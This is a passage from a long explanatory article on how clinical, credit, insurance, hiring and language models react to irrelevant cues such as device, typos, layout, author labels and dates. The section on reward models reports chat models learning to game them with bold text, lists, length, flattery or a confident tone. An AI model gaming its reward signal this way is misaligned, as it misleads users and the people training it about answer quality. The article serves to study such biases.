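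How researchers summarise a long series of scores can matter even more than the cut-off. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local retraining on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. With one maximum score per stay, the AUC was 0.86. When they tested every hour whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, and false alarms per correct alarm rose from 6 to 24.

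Tuttle and colleagues argue that using maximum scores makes the model look better when patients without sepsis go home quickly, because a short stay leaves little time for a false alarm. The median stay without sepsis was under five hours in their data but 86 hours in Kamran and colleagues' data, so the same method may have made the old model look worse. The two versions' AUCs therefore can't be compared directly across these studies. The best evidence that the new version is better comes from Wong and colleagues, who ran both on the same patients.

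In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a later meta-analysis that put the sepsis model's average AUC at 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies in the meta-analysis had tested its first-generation models.

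### When timing is good evidence

In the Boston study of laboratory tests, the timing of a test often predicted three-year survival better than its result did. Timing covered the hour, the day of the week, whether the patient had taken the same test before and, if so, the interval between the two tests.

The time since the previous test was often the most useful part of the data for predicting survival. Among patients who had a normal white blood cell count less than a day after their previous test, 78.9% were alive three years later. When at least a year had passed between tests, three-year survival was 97.4% for patients with an abnormally low count and 95.3% for those with a high one. Doctors rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless they think the patient is ill.

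Whether a test was ordered at all was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests in the full study, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For most of these tests, an order was associated with a higher risk of death. For 22 of them the risk was lower, including cholesterol tests, which doctors tend to order at routine check-ups.

Agniel and colleagues explain that an order at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience and examination of the patient, much of which never appears elsewhere in the record. The order is therefore good evidence for a prognosis. For example, a researcher comparing death rates between two treatments needs to know how ill the patients were at the start. The doctors' orders help to show this, and it doesn't matter for the comparison that the doctors already knew it.

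It does matter for an early warning, because the person who receives the alarm may be the one who placed the order. Using the order can make the prediction more accurate without giving that doctor new information. An alarm that depends on the order may also come too late. At Michigan, the typical order came less than an hour before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, whereas in the survival study the order came years before the outcome.

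A prognosis based on timing depends on local habits. Agniel and colleagues warn that their models might work only at the two hospitals they studied and would need updating as practice changed.

The same input can therefore be appropriate in one product and misleading in another, even within the same hospital. A blood culture order adds little to an alarm for the doctor who placed the order. But it could improve a forecast of how many intensive-care beds the hospital will need tomorrow, because the manager planning the beds doesn't know what each doctor suspects.

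## Credit, insurance and hiring scores that use device, email address or video background

Some companies deliberately base decisions on how customers submit their data. In October 2015 a German online furniture shop began using customers' devices, email providers and typing habits, along with a credit bureau score, to decide who could pay by invoice after delivery. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) uses 270,399 of the shop's invoice purchases to test how well the device, email and typing data, which it calls a digital footprint, predict who will fail to pay.

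The shop intends its model to use the digital footprint, so these features aren't incidental to it, though they may seem incidental to a customer who expects to be judged on their finances.

Customers had 14 days to pay. If they ignored three reminders, the shop passed the claim to a debt collector, which the researchers counted as a default. Customers defaulted on 0.94% of the 254,819 purchases with a credit bureau score, but the rate varied a lot with the footprint.

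| Detail | Lower default rate | Higher default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop: 0.74% | Mobile phone: 2.14% |
| Operating system | iOS: 1.07% | Android: 1.79% |
| Email provider | T-Online: 0.51% | Yahoo: 1.96% |
| Time of purchase | 6 pm to midnight: 0.85% | Midnight to 6 am: 1.97% |
| Name or address typed in lower case | No: 0.84% | Yes: 2.14% |
| Mistake in the email address at first try | No: 0.88% | Yes: 5.09% |

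T-Online is a German internet provider whose customers tend to be better off.

The credit bureau score alone had an AUC of 0.683. A formula that used only the ten footprint variables reached 0.696, and one that used both reached 0.736. When the researchers tested the formulas on purchases not used to fit them, the footprint's lead over the bureau score shrank to 0.007, but the combination still reached 0.728. The footprint is therefore about as informative as the bureau score, and using both is clearly better than using either alone. The two have a correlation of only about 0.1, so they identify different customers as risky.

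No single detail was very informative. The AUC was 0.598 for the email provider, 0.590 for the device and operating system together, 0.549 for lower-case typing and 0.536 for the time of purchase.

### How weak details add up

The researchers' formula is a logistic regression, like the first Epic sepsis model. Each detail multiplies the odds of default by e raised to the power of its weight. Take a customer who clicks on an advert in the evening, using a Windows desktop and an address from Gmx, a common German email provider. If the address contains neither a name nor a number, the formula gives a default risk of about 0.7%. Four changes would raise it:

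- An Android phone has a weight of 1.05, which multiplies the odds by 2.9.
- A Yahoo address has a weight of 0.75, which multiplies them by 2.1.
- Buying after midnight has a weight of 0.79, which multiplies them by 2.2.
- Typing in lower case has a weight of 0.76, which multiplies them by 2.1.

Together, the four details multiply the odds by about 28, and the predicted risk rises to 17%. The shop did not let customers pay by invoice if their predicted risk was above 10%. Its own formula also included the bureau score, so a good credit history could have brought this customer's predicted risk below that limit. The 17% is an extrapolation, because few customers will have all four details.

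### Wider access or a stand-in for income

The main argument for using footprints is that people without a credit history have them too. About 6% of the purchases came from customers without a bureau score. On purchases the formula had not been fitted to, the footprint's AUC was 0.684 for these customers and 0.688 for the others. A lender could therefore use it to find reliable borrowers whom a bureau can't assess.

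The shop may not have given credit to more customers without a bureau score. Berg and colleagues compared the six weeks before and after the shop introduced the footprint. They looked separately at purchases, mostly above €1,100, for which the shop had already been using the bureau score where one existed. The default rate on these purchases fell from 3.62% to 2.33%, while the share of customers offered an invoice rose slightly, from 39.0% to 40.1%. Among customers without a bureau score, however, the share offered an invoice fell from 10.1% to 9.6%. Their default rate also fell, from 11.65% to 6.44%, so the shop was choosing better among them but not accepting a larger share.

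The shop told the researchers that its old losses were not sustainable, so they argue that without the footprint it would have stopped offering these customers invoices. This is plausible, but it depends on the company's account of what it would have done. Before the change, the shop had judged these customers by the area they lived in, which is arguably a cruder stand-in for their finances than the footprint.

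The footprint also redistributed credit among customers who had a bureau score. The share offered an invoice rose by 2.5 percentage points in the middle third of scores and fell by 4.1 percentage points in the lowest third, although some people with a poor score and a good footprint gained access.

The study had no comparison group because the shop switched all customers on the same day. The researchers repeated the analysis for the same weeks of the following year and found no similar fall in defaults, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

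The main objection is that a footprint may be a proxy for things an applicant would contest. Berg and colleagues cite research finding that owning an iOS device is one of the best predictors of an income in the top quarter. They had no income data of their own, so they divided the variables by whether they cost money to change. The device, the operating system and the choice between paid and free email together had an AUC of 0.610. The remaining variables reached 0.674, which the researchers take as a sign that the footprint contains more than income. But a habit that costs nothing to change can still correlate with income. Someone who works late shifts, for example, may shop after midnight.

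The footprint seems to capture more than age and sex. Adding both to the formula, along with the order's size, type, month and region, hardly changed most of the weights. Age was more strongly associated with the bureau score (Cramér's V of 0.20) than with any single footprint variable (0.16 at most). The study did not test ethnicity or nationality.

A mistyped email address is a strong warning sign, but about 95% of customers who made that mistake paid. A lender that rejected them all would be judging each one by the group's average, which economists call statistical discrimination. Berg and colleagues name this as a concern, alongside privacy, in VoxEU's *Digital footprints and credit scoring*. Bureau scores also generalise from groups, but they draw on a person's record of paying bills, which the customer can improve by paying on time.

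Customers might also learn to imitate good payers. In the working paper of the same title, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) explain that a sign anyone can easily fake will eventually become useless, while one that is hard for bad payers to fake can stay informative. A formula fitted to the first months of the data still had an AUC of 0.692 in the last months, so there was no sign of gaming yet, though customers who don't know about the score have no reason to game it.

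Wang (2019), in *Discussion of "On the Rise of FinTechs"*, found the evidence convincing but raised minor issues about sample selection and about applying the results to longer loans. The data cover only customers whom the shop had approved, so nobody knows how the rejected ones would have behaved. The evidence for longer loans is indirect and comes from customers who returned later. If their footprint had looked worse than their bureau score, that score tended to fall.

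Berg and colleagues list other companies besides the furniture shop that use such data, including Klarna, a payment company that then served 60 million shoppers, and the British car insurer Admiral.

### Admiral and the Hotmail address

In 2018 reporters at The Sun, a British newspaper, requested car insurance quotes through price comparison sites. According to Computing's *Admiral Insurance found to give higher quotes to Hotmail users*, they used made-up profiles identical apart from the email address. On GoCompare, Admiral quoted £467.04 to the driver with a Hotmail address and £435.68 to the one with a Gmail address, a difference of about 7%.

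Admiral confirmed that it used email domains. Insurance Times' *Investigation by The Sun finds Hotmail users pay higher premiums* quotes its explanation: "Certain domain names are associated with more accidents than others." Auto Express' *Your Hotmail email address could land you bigger car insurance bills* adds that Admiral described the domain as one of many pieces of information it considered. *Admiral charges Hotmail users more for car insurance* suggests a different reason, that some domains are linked to early cancellations or fraudulent claims.

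MoneySavingExpert (2018), a British consumer website, tried three email addresses on three comparison sites. Some insurers' prices seemed to change with the address, but in no set pattern. Several insurers admitted that they might take the address into account, which is better evidence than the quotes.

Neither test could show whether Hotmail users have more accidents, because that would require Admiral's claims records. Even if they do, that doesn't mean the email address affects how anyone drives, and a careful driver with an old Hotmail account still pays the higher premium.

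### A bookshelf in a job interview

The Munich company Retorio sold software that drew up personality profiles of job applicants from short videos. Journalists at the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested it in 2021. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), which calls the company only a Munich start-up, reports that the developers said the software analysed voice, language, gestures and facial expressions. That list does not include the video background, so the background is an incidental feature by the developers' own description.

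The journalists produced several hundred clips. For some, an actress answered the same interview questions in different outfits, keeping her words and manner the same. For others, video producers digitally altered recordings of a varied group of people. Each comparison changed only one factor.

Software that assesses job screening videos inferred completely different character traits for the same person depending on the background. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that Retorio made the software and that glasses could also change the assessment.

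Each kind of clip avoids a weakness of the other. An actress can't repeat a performance exactly, so part of a score difference between outfits may come from her delivery. Digital editing keeps the performance identical but may leave traces of its own, as the tool that added signs of disease to chest X-rays did.

Retorio's template letter to employees describes the software as a way to see applicants through the eyes of several thousand recruiters, which suggests why a bookshelf might matter. If the model learned from people's impressions of videos, and a bookshelf makes people look more conscientious, the model would learn to reward bookshelves. It would then predict first impressions quite well but personality badly. The letter says the opposite, that the software will help to question the unconscious influences on people's decisions. In *AI video interview*, Retorio also says that its profiles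 are independent of gender, age and ethnicity, a separate claim that the background test doesn't settle.

The test shows that the product's scores depended on the background, but it does not show that anyone missed out on a job as a result, which would depend on how much weight employers gave the scores. Retorio now describes its product mainly as a training platform, although it still mentions pre-screening video applications as a use. The 2021 results may not apply to the current version.

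### Testing a product from outside

The Admiral and Retorio tests are counterfactual audits by people who could not see the model. Like the doctors who photographed moles with and without ink, the testers needed only to control what went in and record what came out. A careful version of such a test has five steps:

1. Prepare a complete application, order or recording.
2. Copy it and change one thing.
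3. Submit both versions the way an ordinary customer would, close together in time, because prices and software change.
4. Submit some exact duplicates as well, to find out how much the output varies by itself.
5. Repeat this with many different profiles and look at the differences within the pairs.

Repetition matters because a single pair proves little. If an insurer's prices fluctuated at random, the Hotmail driver would get the higher quote in half of all pairs, but would get it in ten pairs out of ten only about once in a thousand tries. Several hundred clips are therefore much better evidence than a few quotes. Bayerischer Rundfunk also stresses collecting enough data and removing unwanted influences on the input.

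A paired test can easily miss reliance on a feature when the product gives only a yes or no. In the researchers' formula for the furniture shop, a mistyped email address multiplies the odds of default by about five. For the Windows customer in the example, this raises the risk from 0.7% to 3.7%, which is still below the 10% limit. If the shop's model worked the same way, the shop would offer both test customers an invoice, and the tester would wrongly conclude that typing mistakes didn't matter.

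Changing one detail at a time also misses combined effects. In the example, no single detail takes the customer above about 2%, but all four together lead to a refusal. People who differ in one of these details may well differ in others, so separate tests could understate how differently the product treats two real groups of customers.

Paired quotes also cannot show which groups of people pay more. The Sun's reporters could measure how much a Hotmail address added to a quote, but not whether Hotmail users are older, poorer or more often from a particular background. An auditor needs data about real customers to determine that.

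### What the law restricts

Berg and colleagues say that anti-discrimination laws, such as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, usually prohibit decisions based on race, colour, gender, national origin and religion. A phone's operating system is not on that list, so they expect regulators to ask whether the digital footprint acts as a proxy for a trait that is. The rules also differ between countries. German credit bureaus may use a person's gender, age and previous addresses, but US bureaus may not.

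An insurer can comply with a ban on using a trait such as gender and still charge the groups differently through other inputs. *Admiral charges Hotmail users more for car insurance* cites a study in which British men paid an average of £114 more than women, five years after EU rules banned insurers from using gender to set premiums. The gap doesn't prove that insurers were evading the ban, because men may drive further or choose more expensive cars.

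For hiring, EU law focuses more on who makes the decision. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Challenges facing employers when using AI applications*, advises employers to use AI only to sort, evaluate and recommend applicants, and to leave every final decision to a human. Breaking the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the firm says fines under EU data protection law can be higher. Human review would do little to correct the effect of a bookshelf in the video background, though, unless the recruiter knew that the background had affected the score.

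## Language models that react to typing errors and layout

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited messages from patients to test whether typing errors, stray spaces or a dramatic tone would change a language model's medical advice. Their method was much like the journalists' test of Retorio's software, but with messages instead of videos.

The researchers used 61 messages from invented cancer patients and 147 health questions from the online forum Reddit. These add up to 208, though the paper also gives a total of 225. The four models were GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, which specialises in medicine. Epic, the company behind the sepsis alarm, had already built GPT-4 into its software to help with patient messages, but the researchers wrote their own instructions, so the results apply to GPT-4 and not to Epic's tool.

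Each message had nine edited versions. Simple rules produced five: all capitals, all lower case, exclamation marks instead of full stops, typing errors at 3% of positions, and extra spaces or line breaks at 1.5%. The smaller Llama model wrote the other four, which swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the patient sound uncertain or more colourful.

### One message in two versions

One of the patients is a 51-year-old woman with melanoma who began immunotherapy a month ago. She has had a rash on her arms and legs for a few days and asks whether it is a side effect. The audit of her message works like this:

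1. The model receives her medical record and message and replies as an oncologist. The researchers collect three replies, each with a different random seed.
2. The smaller Llama model reads each reply and extracts three yes-or-no answers: should she manage the problem at home, should she come to a clinic, and does she need a test, a referral or another medical resource?
3. A script adds spaces to the message, so that "developed" becomes "dev eloped", for example. Her record stays the same.
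4. The model replies to the edited message three times, and the researchers extract the answers again.
5. They compare the two sets of answers.

If the advice changes from seeing a doctor to managing the rash at home, the change counts as reduced care. It also counts as an error if clinicians had judged that the patient needed care. Clinicians' judgements were available for 80% of the cancer messages and 60% of the Reddit posts.

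### Separating the edit from chance

A model can give different advice on the same message because its replies are partly random. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore also compared repeated replies to the unedited message and subtracted that rate of change:

effect of the edit = share of answers that change after the edit − share that change on a repeat

Suppose a model recommends home care for the rash in 10% of its replies to the original message and 30% of its replies to the edited one. Two replies to the original will disagree 18% of the time, and a reply to the original will disagree with a reply to the edited version 34% of the time. The measured effect is the difference, 16 points.

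The subtraction can also hide a real effect. If the edit raised the share from 50% to 70%, both rates of disagreement would be 50% and the measured effect would be zero. The method works best when the model answers the unedited prompt fairly consistently.

The table shows the results for the question about managing at home, averaged over the four models. All figures are percentage points above the rate for repeats.

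| Edit | Advice changed | Changed to home care | Wrongly changed to home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

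The last column covers only the messages that clinicians had judged, so its values can exceed those in the column before it. Typing errors changed the advice about as often as extra spaces did, but their effect on changes to home care was too small to be statistically significant.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but that figure is the rate of change in either direction. The underlying paper gives an average of 4.6 points for changes towards home care, although the rows of its table average 3.8.

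The researchers also repeated the test with the randomness switched off and report that 24% of recommendations changed. However, their table gives the same 24% for unedited messages, where no recommendations should change, so this check adds little evidence.

In a separate experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 exam-style and skin-disease cases, some of them through a simulated conversation. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every kind of edit. The researchers take this as a sign of general brittleness. That may be right, but a processing step shared by all the edited versions could also explain why such different edits caused similar drops.

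### Differences between patients

With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Most edits changed the models' advice about visiting a clinic more often for women, and women were more often wrongly told not to go. Several edits changed advice about managing at home more often for men, but women were still more likely to be wrongly told to stay at home.

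Gaps also appeared when the researchers removed the gender markers and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed. The best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, so these groups hardly correspond to real men and women. The groups may partly reflect how serious the cases were, because in the cancer data GPT-4 never recommended urgent action for a patient it guessed to be female.

### When tone is part of the message

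To keep the clinical content the same, the researchers left out sex-specific conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, preserved the tables of diagnoses and drugs, and compared the length and sentiment of the messages before and after editing. They also checked the model-written edits by hand.

Colourful language had the largest effect, but the smaller effect of extra spaces is clearer evidence that the models relied on something irrelevant. A doctor can't learn anything about a rash from a gap in the middle of a word, but might learn something from the patient's tone. The uncertain version of the melanoma patient's message begins "I think I've developed a rash", which makes the rash a little less certain, and the colourful version opens with "Oh god", which could suggest a worse rash.

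One way to judge the tone edits is to see whether people with medical training react to them. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave original and edited cases to 36 medical students, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. The students' advice changed less than the models' when gender or tone was edited. But when GPT-4 turned a case into a conversation and then a summary, the students recommended home care over 30% more often, while the models' advice changed little. The summaries may have left out or played down symptoms.

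Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, repeated the comparison with ten doctors and five other models. GPT-4o matched the doctors on unedited cases (91.7% accuracy against 90.5%) but lost about 10 points when the tone became more colourful. The researchers then kept only the cases where most doctors gave the same advice before and after the edit. On these cases, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points across the gender and tone edits, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0.

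The doctors' accuracy barely changed on these cases, but that is largely because of how the researchers selected the cases. As the researchers acknowledge, two versions may still not have been medically equivalent even when doctors gave the same yes or no answer to both. The models mostly erred towards too much care here, whereas the edits in the first study pushed them towards too little, so a developer can't fix the problem just by making a model more cautious.

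### Steady averages

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on health-related tasks with typing errors, missing words and words replaced by similar-sounding ones. The models were more robust than the researchers had expected. In 151 of 270 combinations, performance either improved or fell by less than 5%. Missing words lowered performance the most and typing errors the least.

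This is compatible with the results on patients' messages, because an average can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions. In *The Medium is the Message*, overall accuracy did not change after the edits, even though more patients were wrongly advised to stay at home.

Larger models seem to be less affected by typing errors. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small models that choose between fixed options. When 20% of the characters had typing errors, a model with 0.8 billion parameters changed 16% of its decisions and one with 9 billion changed 6%. On descriptions of patients awaiting triage, the smaller model changed at most 3% of its decisions, because each description contained several clues to the right answer.

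### The layout of the instructions

Developers face a similar problem when they write a model's instructions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes FormatSpread, a test that runs the same task with different separators, capitals and spacing and reports the range of scores. The paper also cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. Rewording the prompts can also change which of several models scores highest.

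No layout seems to suit every model. *Prompt Design at Scale* cites a comparison of plain text and three structured formats that found none that was best overall. Prompt length could explain some of the differences between formats, so *Format Sensitivity Index* padded all its prompts to the same number of characters. The four models it tested still differed sharply in how much the format mattered.

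### Learning to prefer bold text and lists

Models can also pick up a preference for layout when developers train them on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers train a chat model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model learns from people's choices between answers, so if people tend to choose longer answers with more bold text, it can learn to score length and bold text instead of quality.

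*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured how layout affects models that grade answers. Each pair consisted of an answer with a feature, such as bold text, and the same answer with only that feature removed. There were 200 pairs for each feature. A grader that ignored layout would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, the one with emojis in 86.8% and the one with a list in 75.8%. Reward models varied more. One chose the version with bold text 95.5% of the time but the one with emojis only 15% of the time.

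Fifty per cent isn't always the right target, because a list can make instructions easier to follow. The preference for emojis is harder to defend, because people did not share it in data from a public site where they vote on answers.

Very little data can teach a reward model to prefer lists or bold text. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data without either, and it chose answers with lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, equal to 0.7% of the original data, and the share rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favoring bold text raised the share of bold answers chosen from 57.5% to 88%. Nothing in the original data contradicted the new examples, which probably made the preferences easy to learn.

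A chat model trained with such a reward model can exaggerate the preference, since adding bold text is easier than writing a better answer. In the same study, chat models used more bold text and lists after training with these reward models, especially when they kept generating new answers for the reward model to score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a chat model that learned to write answers far longer than those typical of its reward model's training data, with more headings, bold text and lists.

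### Removing the preference

Deleting every training pair that contains bold text or a list is wasteful. Zhang and colleagues lost 57% of their data this way, and the resulting reward model was worse at judging answers. Their alternative splits the score into two parts:

r = r(quality) + r(layout)

Training fits the sum of the quality and layout scores to people's choices. It also penalizes the quality score for correlating with the number of bold words or list items, and rewards the layout score for doing so. Discarding the layout score after training reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on most tests and gains on some.

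*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects finished reward models without retraining them. It measures possible biases by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text.

Corrections can overshoot, though. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested. Some models whose developers had selected data to discourage wordiness preferred short wrong answers to correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for length can make a chat model exploit other cues, such as flattery or a confident tone, much as the knee X-ray models switched cues.

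A good test therefore needs cases where the better answer has the plainer layout. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects real votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that simply favours long, heavily formatted answers would get these wrong.

### Are newer models less sensitive?

Some of these biases have almost disappeared. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gave the same tests to two graders from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Like the study of patients' messages, it subtracted the changes that occur when a model receives the same prompt again. After this correction, swapping the order of two answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two older graders, but at most 6% for the newer ones.

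GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, whereas all five newer models penalized them, even when the padded answer was better. The newer models also reacted to emotional tone at least as strongly as the older graders did. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may also have made them less clear, which could partly justify the lower marks.

Lukassen and colleagues did not test bold text, lists or emojis, so their results can't show whether the preferences that Zhang and colleagues measured in 2024 persist in these models. They did test other layout changes, on eight cheaper models that return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Rearranging the same request changed about 5% of these models' verdicts. One of them, Kev 4B, changed 6.9% of its verdicts when the question and the two answers appeared in separate fields. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because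 Kev 4B gave the same verdict every time it received an identical request.

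## Language models that react to source names and dates

Language models often receive a text's author and date as a short label beside the text. Researchers can change the label without changing the text, which makes a counterfactual audit easy to run.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested whether naming a statement's author changes how much language models agree with it. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, such as mask rules and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0% to 100%. It rated each statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with a label such as "a person", "a person from China" or the name of one of the models, for a total of 192,000 ratings across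 the four models.

Without a source label, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing the text to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2 points. On Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza together, DeepSeek's ratings fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fell by 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Those three topics account for about half of DeepSeek's overall drop.

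DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a call for universal public health care 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale therefore think the ratings depend on how well a statement fits the view expected of its author, and doubt that hostility towards Chinese people is the cause.

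The prompt asked only for "agreement", so a model may have interpreted the question as asking whether the statement suited its author. The ratings don't show that the models would also find the same text less accurate or less well written.

### Author names and current models

In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing quality of four of Popov's own documents from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed between versions, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen", and each model scored every version 152 times.

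On average, documents under the name "Chen" scored at most 0.05 points lower than those under "Sergey", but this average combines larger effects in opposite directions. Gemini gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" for an exam answer and 0.35 points less for a book extract. Sonnet's marks for the book extract varied by up to 0.85 points depending on the filename, which is 44% of the gap between the documents it scored highest and lowest.

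None of the three models consistently favoured files that carried its own name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) did find such a preference. Its judges gave identical material an average score of about 4.9 when it was labelled as their own and 4.5 when it was labelled as another source's, regardless of who had written it.

How a label reaches the model may explain some of these differences. When Popov put the filename in the prompt, a Claude label raised Sonnet's mark for the exam answer by 0.69 points. When Sonnet opened the document as an uploaded file, the same label lowered the mark by 0.28 points, although the surrounding software also differed. In 2026, leading economics journals began using an AI tool, Refine.ink, to check submissions, but Popov did not test it.

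Some judgements seem less sensitive to labels. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. People rated comments with logical fallacies 2.40 on average without a label and 3.35 when the comments were labelled as human-written. Ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly between any two labels. Raters can look for a specific fallacy, whereas agreement and writing quality are vaguer criteria. The labels also distinguished only between human and AI authors, so this result doesn't contradict the one on nationality.

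### Fake dates in search results

Search systems often use a language model to reorder the passages that a simpler search has found. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether seven such models preferred passages that looked new. For each query, the procedure was:

1. The model ranks 100 passages by relevance.
2. The researchers put an invented publication date before each passage. The year is 1925 plus the passage's rank, so the first passage gets 1926 and the last gets 2025.
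3. The model ranks the dated passages again.
4. The researchers compare the two lists.

Suppose the passage at rank 58, now dated 1983, rises to rank 8. The 50 passages it overtakes each drop one place, and the one at rank 10, dated 1935, leaves the top ten. The average year in the top ten rises by (1983 − 1935)/10 = 4.8 years, although the other 99 passages have each moved at most one place.

The largest average shift Fang and colleagues found was 4.78 years, for the smaller Llama 3 model, and the smallest was 0.82 years, for the larger Qwen2.5 model. Some individual passages moved by up to 95 places.

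These figures probably overstate the preference for new dates. The top ten passages start with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that enters the top ten has a newer date than the one it replaces, even if the model ignores dates and just ranks a little differently the second time. Fang and colleagues describe no control run without dates, or with the dates in random order, that would show how much of the shift happens anyway.

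A second experiment used pairs of passages that human assessors had judged equally relevant. The researchers dated the model's preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, and the model reversed its choice in 8.9% to 25.2% of pairs, depending on the model. This is better evidence because the order of the passages stayed the same. But adding any text might flip some close decisions, and the researchers could have measured how many by giving the newer date to the passage the model already preferred.

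Larger models were generally less affected in both experiments. All seven are now old, and the set included nothing newer than GPT-4o and Qwen2.5.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo slow down in December?

Many chat systems also put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. In December 2023, ChatGPT users complained that it had become lazy, and some suspected that it had learned from people to do less work before the holidays. The developer Rob Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with the date in the system prompt set to either May or December. He collected 477 replies for each month. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, which is 5% shorter (t-test, p < 0.0000003).

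*Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that the researcher Ian Arawjo objected to the t-test because the reply lengths did not follow the normal distribution it assumes. Arawjo used a test suited to such data and found no significant difference. The objection is weak by itself, since a t-test is usually reliable on non-normal data with 477 replies per group. The failure to find the effect again is a better reason for doubt. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints about laziness and, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, said the change "certainly isn't intentional".

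Lynch compared only two prompts, and almost any small change to a prompt can affect the output a little, so even a real difference would not have shown that the model wrote less in December because of the season. To show that, a researcher would have to test many dates and find that winter dates led to shorter replies.

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024, measuring accuracy but not response length. The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 points on mathematics. Accuracy followed no seasonal pattern, and its median correlation with date over the year was 0.02. A date that helped one model was no more likely than chance to help another.

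The gap between the best and worst of 366 dates exaggerates the difference a user would notice. For one Llama model, the typical variation between dates was 0.78% of its average accuracy, compared with 0.61% for changing how many questions the computer processed at once. The effect also appears in commercial models. GPT-5.1's accuracy on one set of difficult science questions varied by up to 4 points from 3 to 9 December 2025, but its score was the same whenever the researchers repeated a test on the same day.

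A steady score can also hide changes to individual answers, as it did with the edited patient messages. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested six open models on four benchmarks. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed whether the answer was right on a median of 6.6% of questions, while the total score changed by only 2.3 points. None of the 11 evaluation tools they examined fixes the date by default. Fixing it made their results exactly repeatable, but the score still depended on which date they chose.

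### Text that reveals its own source

A model can favour a source for its writing style, even when the source is not labelled. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose between two products based on their adverts. Both adverts described the same product, but a person wrote one and a language model wrote the other.

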